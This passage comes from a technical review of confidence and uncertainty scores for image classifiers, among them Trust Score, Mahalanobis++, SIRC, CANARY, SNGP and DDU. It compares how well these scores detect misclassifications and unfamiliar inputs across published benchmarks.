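On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 7.04 milliseconds per image for MSP and 10.31 milliseconds with a search of the full training set. Searching a random 1% of the training set took 7.04 milliseconds and detected unfamiliar images as well as the full search. Their score uses only distance, so the result may not hold for neighbour agreement, which needs enough examples of every class near the input.

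Hashimoto and colleagues tested approximate search with a score that uses labels. Marking names requires a search for every word, so it is easy to see how much computation the searches take. Each row of the table adds one shortcut to those in the row above.

| Search | Time | Original neighbours found | ECE | E-AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 2.49 s | | 7.79% | 21.90 |
| Exact | 4.99 s | 100% | 1.78% | 20.14 |
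| With compressed vectors | 3.32 s | 21.3% | 1.96% | 20.23 |
| And only some groups | 3.31 s | 18.6% | 1.92% | 20.13 |
| And fewer dimensions | 2.87 s | 0.02% | 2.14% | 20.12 |

The ranking hardly changed even when the search found almost none of the original neighbours, though calibration got somewhat worse. Other examples from the same region may work equally well for ranking, or the neighbours may contribute little to the ranking on this task. On sentence pairs, which need only one search each, exact search raised the total time from 8.41 to 9.08 seconds, while MC dropout took 157.52 seconds.

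### Distances to class centres, learned from errors

A method that represents each class by a single point avoids the search altogether. Xing, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration*, train the embedding so that each image lies close to the centre of its class. Every training step draws a random set of classes and averages the embeddings of a few examples from each to obtain its centre c. Other examples from the same classes then receive the probabilities

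pₖ = exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖),

and training minimises their cross-entropy. An example at distances 1 and 3 from two centres gets the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. This is the neighbour agreement formula with class centres in place of neighbours, so adding 10 to every distance again changes nothing. After training, each centre is the average of all training embeddings in the class, and the network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

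Xing and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily to almost zero as an image's distance from its true class centre increased. This partly follows from the method, because an image far from its true class centre is likely to be closer to another class's centre. Distance to the predicted class centre was a less reliable guide to accuracy. The true class of a new image is unknown, so a second, small network has to estimate the image's distance from its true class centre.

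This second network learns only from images that the classifier gets wrong during training:

1. It reads the embedding of a misclassified image and outputs a spread σ for each dimension.
2. The method adds random noise with this spread to the embedding.
3. Training adjusts σ to make the noisy embedding more likely to fall near the true centre. The farther away that centre is, the larger σ has to be.

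For a new image, the method draws 20 noisy embeddings and averages the probability of the predicted class. For example, if three draws gave 0.95, 0.80 and 0.20, the confidence would be 0.65. Training both networks together also provides more errors to learn from, because the classifier makes many mistakes early on that it later corrects.

The next table shows ECE, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Temperature scaling | Xing and colleagues | Ensemble of four |
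|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 19.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary training, though the ensembles were more accurate. Training took 1.4 times as long as usual on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 times as long on CIFAR-100.

Good calibration depended on training the second network only on misclassified images. When it was trained on all training images, ECE on CIFAR-100 was 18.9%, almost as high as with cross-entropy. Correctly classified images, which are already close to their centres, dominated this training, so the network learned to add little noise. On CIFAR-10, the average σ was 0.203 with all images and 0.740 with only misclassified ones.

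Xing and colleagues report ECE and cross-entropy but not AUROC, so the gain may come partly from lower confidence overall rather than a better ranking. Comparing their method against the same classifier with one fixed σ for all images would show whether the second network identifies likely errors.

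## Measuring distance from the predicted class

If an input's distance to every neighbour grows by the same amount, its neighbour agreement score stays the same, even when the input ends up far from the training examples. Other scores change in this case because they use the ratio between distances or the distances themselves.

### Ratios and absolute distances

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the Trust Score, which compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class:

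1. For each training example, find the distance to its tenth nearest neighbour of the same class. A large distance means that the example lies in a region of low density.
2. In each class, remove the share α of examples with the largest such distances, since these may be outliers.
3. For a new input, find the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
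4. Compute

   Trust Score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

The score is above 1 if the closest remaining example has the predicted label, and below 1 if it has a different one.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding f(x) lies from the mean μ_c of a class, relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction:

M_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

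The covariance matrix Σ describes how the training embeddings spread around their own class means, averaged over all classes. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 4 and 0.25. A step of 2 from the mean of class c adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance M_c(x) along the first dimension but 2²/0.25 = 16 along the second, where a step that large is much rarer. The confidence score is the negative of the smallest M_c(x) over all classes.

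The k-th neighbour distance is simpler still. The score is minus the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example, whatever that example's label. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) rescale every embedding to length 1 before measuring distances, and use k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

In the earlier example, the nearest class A training example is at distance 1.0 and the nearest class B training example is at 1.5. The table shows how changes affect the scores, using k = 1 for the neighbour distance.

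| Case | Trust Score | Distance to nearest example | Neighbour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicts A | 1.50 | 1.0 | 0.750 |
| Same, all distances plus 10 | 1.05 | 11.0 | 0.750 |
| Same, all distances times 10 | 1.50 | 10.0 | 0.994 |
| Original distances, network predicts B | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.250 |

Adding 10 to the distances brings the Trust Score close to 1, the value for an input equally far from both classes, and sharply increases the absolute distance. Changing the prediction to B lowers the Trust Score and neighbour agreement but does not change the absolute distance. The Trust Score therefore detects predictions that conflict with the nearest training examples, while absolute distance detects inputs that are unlike anything in the training set. Mahalanobis distance is also an absolute distance, because it uses the closest class mean whichever class the network predicts.

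The Trust Score is also low for some unfamiliar inputs. If class A has one example at 0 on a line and class B has one at 10, the score is 9 for an input at 1, 1.2 for an input at −50 and 1.002 for an input at −5,000. Neighbour agreement was almost 1 for all three inputs. But the Trust Score is also 1 for an input at 5, halfway between the classes, so a user can't tell from a low score whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

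### What the Trust Score guarantee covers

Jiang and colleagues prove that the Trust Score can reveal when a classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always predicts the most probable class for an input. The main assumptions are:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and every class has a positive probability.
- Most examples of each class lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions, and the share that does not is smaller than α.
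- The density of each class changes neither too abruptly nor too gradually at the edge of its dense region.
- If an input's distance to one class's dense region is less than 1 − γ times its distance to another's, the closer class is more probable.

With enough training examples, the result then holds with high probability for every input and every classifier. If the Trust Score is sufficiently below 1 − γ, the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and if it is sufficiently above 1/(1 − γ), the two agree. If γ is 0.2 and the estimation error is negligible, these thresholds are 0.8 and 1.25. The original score of 1.50 in the example would then imply agreement, but 1.05 is between the thresholds, so the result would not establish whether the classifiers agree.

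Most of the result follows directly from the last assumption, that closer classes are more probable. The proof also shows that a finite training set is enough to locate the dense regions, and that the error depends on d rather than on the full size of the embedding. One term in the error bound is proportional to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of training examples. Having a thousand times more examples divides this term by 5.6 if d is 2, but by only 1.2 if d is 20.

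A prediction that agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier can also be wrong, because even that classifier sometimes misclassifies ambiguous inputs. Jiang and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee that the score predicts misclassification.

On five small public datasets, the Trust Score identified correct predictions and errors more precisely than the classifier's own confidence, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It also beat a ratio of the distances to the two closest classes, which doesn't use the predicted label. But its advantage shrank as training made a digit classifier more accurate. With convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the Trust Score brought little or no improvement, and *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* describes the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Removing low-density examples did not help on these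 image datasets.

### Mahalanobis distance and the length of embeddings

Mahalanobis distance fits the data well if the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate both conditions. In particular, embedding lengths vary much more than this model allows, both within and between classes.

The length of an embedding can make its Mahalanobis distance misleading. In SwinV2-B, a large image network, longer embeddings tended to have larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short embeddings, so the detector accepted them as familiar. Even a plain black image can pass, because it activates the network only weakly and so often has a short embedding.

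Mahalanobis++, a correction to the Mahalanobis distance, divides every embedding by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. For example, the embedding (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (6, 8) points in the same direction but is twice as long, so it also becomes (0.6, 0.8).

They tested this on 44 ImageNet networks with five collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The three individual networks were chosen for this report from those pretrained on a larger image collection.

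| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 52.7 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 41.7 | 33.6 | 24.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Normalisation helped in 41 of the 44 networks. One exception was ViT-B/16, whose embedding lengths already roughly matched those expected under a normal distribution. Müller and Hein also measured how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared variance. Normalisation reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B, but in ViT-B/16 it was 0.05 both before and after, so there was little to correct.

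The correction does not help every network reject simple artificial images. In a test on 17 kinds of synthetic image, a method failed on a kind if it accepted at least 10% of those images. With SwinV2-B, ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 kinds, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none. But with one version of another network, DeiT3-B/16, the correction raised the number of failures from 14 to 15.

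### Why a good novelty detector can be a poor error detector

A perfect novelty detector ranks every familiar input above every unfamiliar one, even if the network misclassifies the familiar input. A perfect score for selective classification ranks every correct prediction above every error, so the two tasks conflict over familiar inputs that the network misclassifies.

Suppose a test set contains 90 correct predictions, 10 errors and some unfamiliar inputs, and a confidence score gives them the values 3, 1 and 2. Its AUROC is 1 for error detection (separating correct predictions from errors) and 0.90 for novelty detection (separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs). If the score of the errors rises from 1 to 3, the AUROC for novelty detection rises to 1, but the AUROC for error detection falls to 0.5. Both scores separate correct predictions from unfamiliar inputs perfectly, but with the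 new one, any threshold that accepts the correct predictions also accepts all the errors.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared the energy score with MSP in ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The energy score was better at detecting unfamiliar images, in this case iNaturalist photographs of plants, because it gave errors scores closer to those of correct predictions. It separated the unfamiliar images from correct predictions about as well as MSP did.

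Both columns of the table show AUROC, in per cent, for separating correct predictions from inputs that the system should reject. The second column averages over nine collections of unfamiliar images. The residual is the part of an embedding outside the main directions in which the training embeddings vary, and ViM combines the residual's length with the energy score.

| Score | Errors | Unfamiliar images |
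|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41 | 91.00 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 92.06 |
| ViM | 80.62 | 92.34 |
| Residual length | 47.59 | 58.45 |

ViM is slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images but almost 10 points worse at detecting errors. Its results on unfamiliar images also vary widely. ViM had an AUROC of 99.82 on random noise, compared with 89.33 for MSP, but only 78.90 on images from classes similar to the known ones, where MSP had 85.59.

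Shin and Kim found even larger losses. They tested error detection on five ImageNet networks under 77 conditions each, 385 in total. Of the 77 conditions, 75 combine 15 kinds of image corruption with five levels of severity. The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that networks often misclassify, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings. The table shows the average AUROC of some of the 19 existing scores on three of the networks.

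| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |

On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance ranked a random error above a random correct prediction 58% of the time. On the same trained network, it accepted only 25.7% of unfamiliar images, far fewer than MSP. Both studies also used the same ConvNeXt-B network, where normalisation made Mahalanobis distance better at detecting unfamiliar images but slightly worse at detecting errors. Normalisation had the opposite effects on ViT-B/16.

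Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.800 with the same ViT-B/16 on ObjectNet, another collection of photographs of everyday objects, so the result of 0.423 is not typical of the method or even of this network. The difference may come partly from implementation details, but it is large enough that users should test the score on their own kind of data.

### Adding distance to softmax confidence

Xia and Bouganis combine scores to detect unfamiliar inputs without losing MSP's ability to detect errors. Their method, SIRC, uses a primary score S₁, such as MSP, and a secondary score S₂ that is lower for unfamiliar inputs, such as minus the length of the residual. With MSP as S₁, the combined score is

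C = −(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

They set a to three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on familiar data, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation. The table shows the combined score for an MSP of 0.9. The last column shows the MSP that would give an input with an average S₂ the same combined score.

| S₂ | Combined score | Equivalent MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.105 | 0.90 |
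| 3 standard deviations below | −0.200 | 0.81 |
| 5 standard deviations below | −0.839 | 0.20 |

For most familiar inputs, the ranking stays close to that of MSP, because S₂ has a strong effect only when its value is unusually low.

In the ResNet-50 experiments, SIRC with MSP and the residual reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 43.25% to 34.98%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. The share of errors accepted barely changed, from 52.13% to 52.10%. Most of the reduction in unfamiliar images accepted came from a few collections. The share of random noise images accepted fell from 56.83% to 10.97%, but the share of colonoscopy images accepted rose slightly, from 26.52% to 27.31%.

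### How CANARY measures distance within a class

Shin and Kim propose a combination called CANARY, which differs from SIRC in that its distance depends on the predicted class. It needs no further training of the network:

1. Collect the embeddings of all training images that the network classifies correctly. Compute their mean μ and their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
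2. Remove the first 512 principal components from every embedding:

   r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(f(x) − μ),

   where the columns of V are those components. For ViT-B/16, this reduces an embedding of 768 numbers to a residual that 256 numbers can describe.
3. For a new input, find the distance d from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
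4. Convert both scores to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. Let sₘ be the share of these images whose MSP is no higher than the input's, and let sᵣ be the share whose distance is larger than d.
5. Combine the logarithms:

   S = w ln sₘ + (1 − w) ln sᵣ.

The weight w is the only setting tuned for each network. To choose it, Shin and Kim maximise AUROC on half of the ordinary validation images, check it on the other half, and average the results of five random splits.

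Suppose one input has a high MSP for its prediction but is unusual for the class, with sₘ = 0.60 and sᵣ = 0.05. Another has a lower MSP but is typical, with sₘ = 0.40 and sᵣ = 0.50. If w is 0.80, the combined scores are −1.01 and −0.87, so the typical input ranks higher. If w is 0.95, the scores are −0.64 and −0.91, so the unusual input ranks higher, as it does with MSP alone.

If an input is farther away than every validation image, its sᵣ is 0 and the logarithm is minus infinity. All such inputs would then tie for the lowest score, regardless of their MSP. Replacing 0 with a small positive number avoids this.

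### Does distance repeat what MSP already contains?

The argument for CANARY starts from the fact that MSP reduces the whole embedding to one number. At any point in the embedding space of ViT-B/16, MSP changes fastest in one direction, and small steps in the 767 directions perpendicular to it leave MSP almost unchanged. Shin and Kim acknowledge that this is true only locally and does not show which of those directions contain evidence of errors.

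Cross-entropy separates the classes along directions that the output layer uses, which probably explains their finding that MSP already contains most class-related distance. An image halfway between cats and dogs will then have both a low MSP and a Trust Score near 1, so the Trust Score adds little. Distance does add information when an image has a high MSP for "cat" but differs from other cats in directions that hardly affect the output.

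The small remaining benefit of using the predicted class can still matter on difficult images. On ImageNet-A, adding distance within the predicted class improved on MSP for every network, but distance to the whole training set made the ranking worse for ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim also used the same formula to combine MSP with a residual-type score that does not use the predicted class. They tested two versions on four networks, and the result was worse than MSP in six of the eight cases.

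Removing the principal components seems to matter much less. When Shin and Kim varied the number removed from none to 90% of the dimensions, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 on each of the five main networks. They explain that the combination discounts the information repeated from MSP whether or not the components are removed, although they also write that a detector can avoid repeating MSP only by removing them. If their explanation is right, the main benefit of this step is that it makes the stored vectors smaller.

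The evidence is clearer for using neighbours instead of Mahalanobis distance. The residuals of each class are close to normally distributed in ViT-B/16, but extreme values are much more common in Swin-B. Fitting a normal distribution with a separate covariance for each class gave an AUROC of 0.748 on ViT-B/16 and 0.740 on Swin-B. The neighbour distance gave 0.747 and 0.760, so it worked well on both models without assuming a particular distribution.

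### How much CANARY improves the ranking

The table shows AUROC on ordinary ImageNet images and average AUROC over the 77 shifted conditions. SIRC here uses MSP and the length of the residual.

| Network | MSP, ordinary | Weight w | MSP, shifted | SIRC, shifted | CANARY, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 |
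| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 |

The gain on ViT-B/16 is tiny. Among 10,000 random pairs of a correct prediction and an error, CANARY puts about 8 more in the right order than MSP. On EfficientNet-B4, CANARY puts about 88 more in the right order, and E-AURC falls by 11%, from 0.0875 to 0.0780. The extra computation takes only about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

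The gains are largest on natural changes in the images and on networks whose MSP is worse at ranking predictions. For EfficientNet-B4, AUROC rose from 0.8133 to 0.8413 on ImageNet-R and from 0.6240 to 0.6396 on ImageNet-A, but only from 0.8473 to 0.8518 on images with added noise. For ViT-B/16, the gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A were about 0.002.

Shin and Kim conclude that the AUROC of MSP on ordinary images predicts how much CANARY will help. They compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same architecture and pretraining data but different fine-tuning. On shifted images, the version with an AUROC of 0.8651 gained 0.42 percentage points, and the version with an AUROC of 0.8783 gained 0.08. They say this isolates the quality of MSP as the cause, but the embeddings of the two versions also differ. In Müller and Hein's tests, ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted 54.2% of unfamiliar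 images with the first version and 25.7% with the second. The pattern is useful for deciding where to try CANARY, but its cause remains uncertain.

CANARY's most practical advantage is that it rarely ranks predictions worse than MSP does. Its E-AURC was at least as good as MSP's in 382 of the 385 conditions. Its AUROC was at least as good in 379 and never fell more than 0.0002 below MSP's. The Trust Score matched or beat MSP's AUROC in only 17 conditions and fell up to 0.133 below it in the rest. CANARY is stable partly by design, because a weight close to 1 keeps its ranking close to MSP's. The 385 conditions are also far from independent, since the 75 corrupted test sets for each network contain altered copies of the same photographs.

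Other scores beat CANARY outside the five main networks. On DINOv2, a network whose embedding was learned without labels, SIRC with a different secondary score reached 0.8550, compared with 0.8538 for CANARY and 0.8519 for MSP. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images with a WideResNet, Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.7932, better than both CANARY (0.7882) and MSP (0.7871).

SIRC's AUROC was up to 0.039 lower than MSP's in these tests, probably because its fixed settings can give S₂ too much influence when corruption changes many embeddings at once. CANARY's weight limits this influence. But SIRC is designed to reject images of unknown classes as well as misclassified images, and all the images in the 385 conditions show known classes. CANARY's advantage in these tests therefore does not show that it would be better at rejecting both.

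### Errors that look typical of the wrong class

Neither distance nor MSP can detect an error if the input looks like a typical example of the wrong class. Suppose the embedding of a wolf photograph lies in the middle of the embeddings of the husky training images, and the network predicts "husky". The MSP is high, all the nearest neighbours are huskies, and the Trust Score is well above 1. The Mahalanobis distance is small, and CANARY's residual is ordinary for the class. A confidence score computed from this embedding cannot separate the wolf from a real husky with the same embedding.

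Shin and Kim acknowledge this blind spot but argue that it covers only some of the difficult natural images, since CANARY still improves on MSP on ImageNet-A. Even so, CANARY's AUROC there was only 0.687 for ViT-B/16 and 0.556 for ResNet-50, so many errors remain hard to detect. They suggest adding the distance to the decision boundary or evidence from the raw image. Distance to the boundary is unlikely to help with the wolf, whose embedding is well inside the husky region, so evidence from the image or from a different network seems more promising.

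Knowledge about the classes can expose errors that are only partly typical. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, described 43 kinds of traffic sign by shape, colour, pictogram, number and whether the sign is crossed out. They then trained a linear map from a classifier's last hidden layer to these attributes. The confidence score compares the resulting vector s with the description t of the predicted sign:

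distance = 1 − (s · t) / (‖s‖ ‖t‖).

If s matches t exactly on four of the five attributes and has a different value for the fifth, the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. In one case, the classifier mistook an "end of no overtaking" sign for "no overtaking". The attributes read from the hidden layer were round, red, crossed out, cars and no number. No sign in the list has this combination. A colour fringe in the photograph probably caused the "red" reading.

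This score detected errors slightly less well than MC dropout with 100 passes and slightly better than a nearest-neighbour score without retraining. The classifier made only about 100 errors on the test set, so these small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The method can detect an error only if the hidden layer still contains an attribute that conflicts with the predicted class. If all the attributes match the wrong sign, the distance is close to 0 and the method misses the error, as in the wolf example.

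## Failures on shifted, unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

Most of the results so far come from inputs that resemble the training data. A deployed classifier also receives damaged images, images from new places, images of things it has no class for, and sometimes images that someone has deliberately altered. A confidence threshold that works on familiar inputs can accept many errors on these images, and which scores fail depends on how the images differ from the training data.

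### Confidence that grows far from the training data

Many image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such networks assign some class a confidence close to 100% on inputs far enough from their training data.

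A two-class linear classifier shows why. It uses its two input numbers as the logits for classes A and B, so MSP depends only on the gap between them. The table shows the input (1.2, 0.8) multiplied by increasing factors.

| Factor | Input | Logit gap | MSP | MSP at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 12, 8 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 120, 80 | 40 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

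If all training examples have values between 0 and 2, the last input is unlike any of them, yet it gets the highest confidence. Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence, because it divides a growing gap by a fixed number.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't return to it, so an input moving outward from zero in a fixed direction eventually reaches a region it never leaves. From then on the network behaves like the linear example, and the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, assuming only that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

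Pixel values have a fixed range, so a real image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. To see whether the effect still matters within that range, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, and on every dataset at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

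MSP, entropy and the margin all fail when a network is nearly certain of the wrong class on an unfamiliar input. An ensemble helps only if its members become certain of different classes. If three of five networks are nearly certain of class A and two of class B, the average probability of A is about 0.6, but if all five are nearly certain of A, it is close to 1. Neighbour agreement can also stay near 1 because it ignores how far away the neighbours are.

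Absolute distance does better here. Because the output layer is linear, the logits can grow without limit only if the embedding's length does, and then its distance from the training embeddings grows too. Rescaling embeddings to length 1, as Mahalanobis++ does, removes this protection because it keeps only the embedding's direction, which settles while the length keeps growing.

Hein and colleagues also tried to remove the problem with a training method, ACET, which adds noise images to every mini-batch and trains the network to have low confidence on them and on their close variants. On a CIFAR-10 network, ACET reduced the average MSP on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 without raising the test error. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, the average MSP stayed at 0.76. The theorem still applies to networks trained this way. With CIFAR-100 as the training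 set, noise had to be scaled by a median factor of 9.9 to reach 99.9% confidence, with or without ACET. Once the pixel values were back in the valid range, 99.8% of the images kept a confidence above 95% in the ordinary network, while none did in the ACET network.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar embeddings

Distance scores can also fail because the network gives very different inputs the same embedding, a problem called feature collapse. Suppose a network reads two numbers, and only the first helps to separate the training classes. Training may then reduce the weight of the second number to zero, so the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) get the same embedding. No score computed from the embedding can separate them, whether it uses neighbours, class means or the softmax output. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) explains that ordinary training does not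 tie the distance between two inputs to the distance between their embeddings.

The usual remedy is to require such a link:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖,

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit stops different inputs from landing on the same point, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from moving the embedding a long way.

Networks built from residual blocks can meet this requirement. Each block outputs its input plus a correction, x + g(x). If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, where α is below 1, the block multiplies that distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. With α = 0.5, two inputs that start 2 apart end up between 1 and 3 apart.

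Spectral normalisation limits α during training. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if the norm exceeds a limit c, multiplies the weights by c divided by the norm. If the norm is 2 and the limit is 0.9, the method multiplies the weights by 0.45.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Ten blocks with α = 0.5 can shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* also notes that practical versions set α above 1. This removes the lower bound on distances, since a block could then subtract its input from itself and map everything to zero. The paper shows a weaker result instead, that under fairly mild conditions residual blocks preserve the distances between blurred versions of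 their inputs.

Two well-known methods use spectral normalisation:

- SNGP, from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training embeddings.
- DDU, from Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, keeps the softmax layer. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of each class and treats inputs in regions of low density as unfamiliar. It uses softmax entropy to judge ambiguity only where the density is high.

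Both require retraining the network with residual connections. On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten networks. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the ordinary network's.

The next table shows AUROC, in per cent. The first two result columns come from Mukhoti and colleagues, who tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 detect unfamiliar images. The last two come from *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021), which tests whether the scores detect errors on corrupted images. The two papers use different networks, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

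| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 images | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 78.2 | 76.2 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 63.5 |
| Ensemble | 97.7 | 92.1 | 85.0 | 82.4 |

DDU matches an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images but is the worst of the four methods at detecting errors. On simulated driving scenes in which the weather and time of day changed, its AUROC for errors was 46.7%, below chance. Postels and colleagues explain that DDU relies on an input's position in the embedding, which reflects much besides correctness, whereas SNGP derives its uncertainty from its predictions. They write that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy, but on the driving scenes it was marginally behind, at 85.3% against 85.4%.

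DDU also performs poorly on harder unfamiliar images. ImageNet-O contains images of unknown classes selected to fool ImageNet networks. Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of 59.4% for DDU on these images with a ResNet-50 and 63.2% with a wider network, while softmax entropy was at chance. DDU reached only 51.7% with VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

It is unclear how much spectral normalisation itself contributes. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network detected house numbers with an AUROC of 94.5% without it and 94.1% with it. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that distance-preserving constraints can help on simple tasks such as MNIST, but bring no significant gain on harder ones and make networks generalise worse to shifted inputs.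 Postels and colleagues found no strong relation between the strength of the constraint and the quality of the score. They suspect the problem is the distance being preserved, because Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of difference in content. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change this distance more than replacing a small object in it.

Newer evidence is more favorable to SNGP, at least outside image classification. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generated target values for real tables of data from known processes, so that they could calculate the expected error of every prediction. Of 17 methods, SNGP and one other came closest to the true uncertainty. Most of the rest tracked the spread of plausible answers but missed systematic errors in the predictor. The result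 may not carry over to photographs, because differences between columns of a table may be more meaningful than differences between pixels.

### How softmax scores fare when the data change

The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues covers a wider range of changes. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell apes from bears. The benchmark separates changes that leave the right answer among the known classes from those that do not:

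- **Corruption:** a photograph of an ape is blurred or noisy.
- **New subclass:** the photograph shows a breed of ape that was not in the training data.
- **New but related class:** it shows a meerkat.
- **New and unrelated class:** it shows a house number.

They used six datasets, including tissue slides and photographs from wildlife cameras, and compared softmax scores with MC dropout, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, another learned confidence output, the largest logit and Mahalanobis distance. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Every image of an unknown class counts as an error, which raises all the values in the last three rows.

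| Test images | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| Wildlife photographs, shifted | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 images added | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers added | 456 | 452 | 470 |
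| House numbers with unknown digits added | 147 | 146 | 124 |

MSP was best or nearly best whenever the right answer was a known class. Mahalanobis distance was better than MSP on two of the three tests with unknown classes but much worse on new subclasses. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures.

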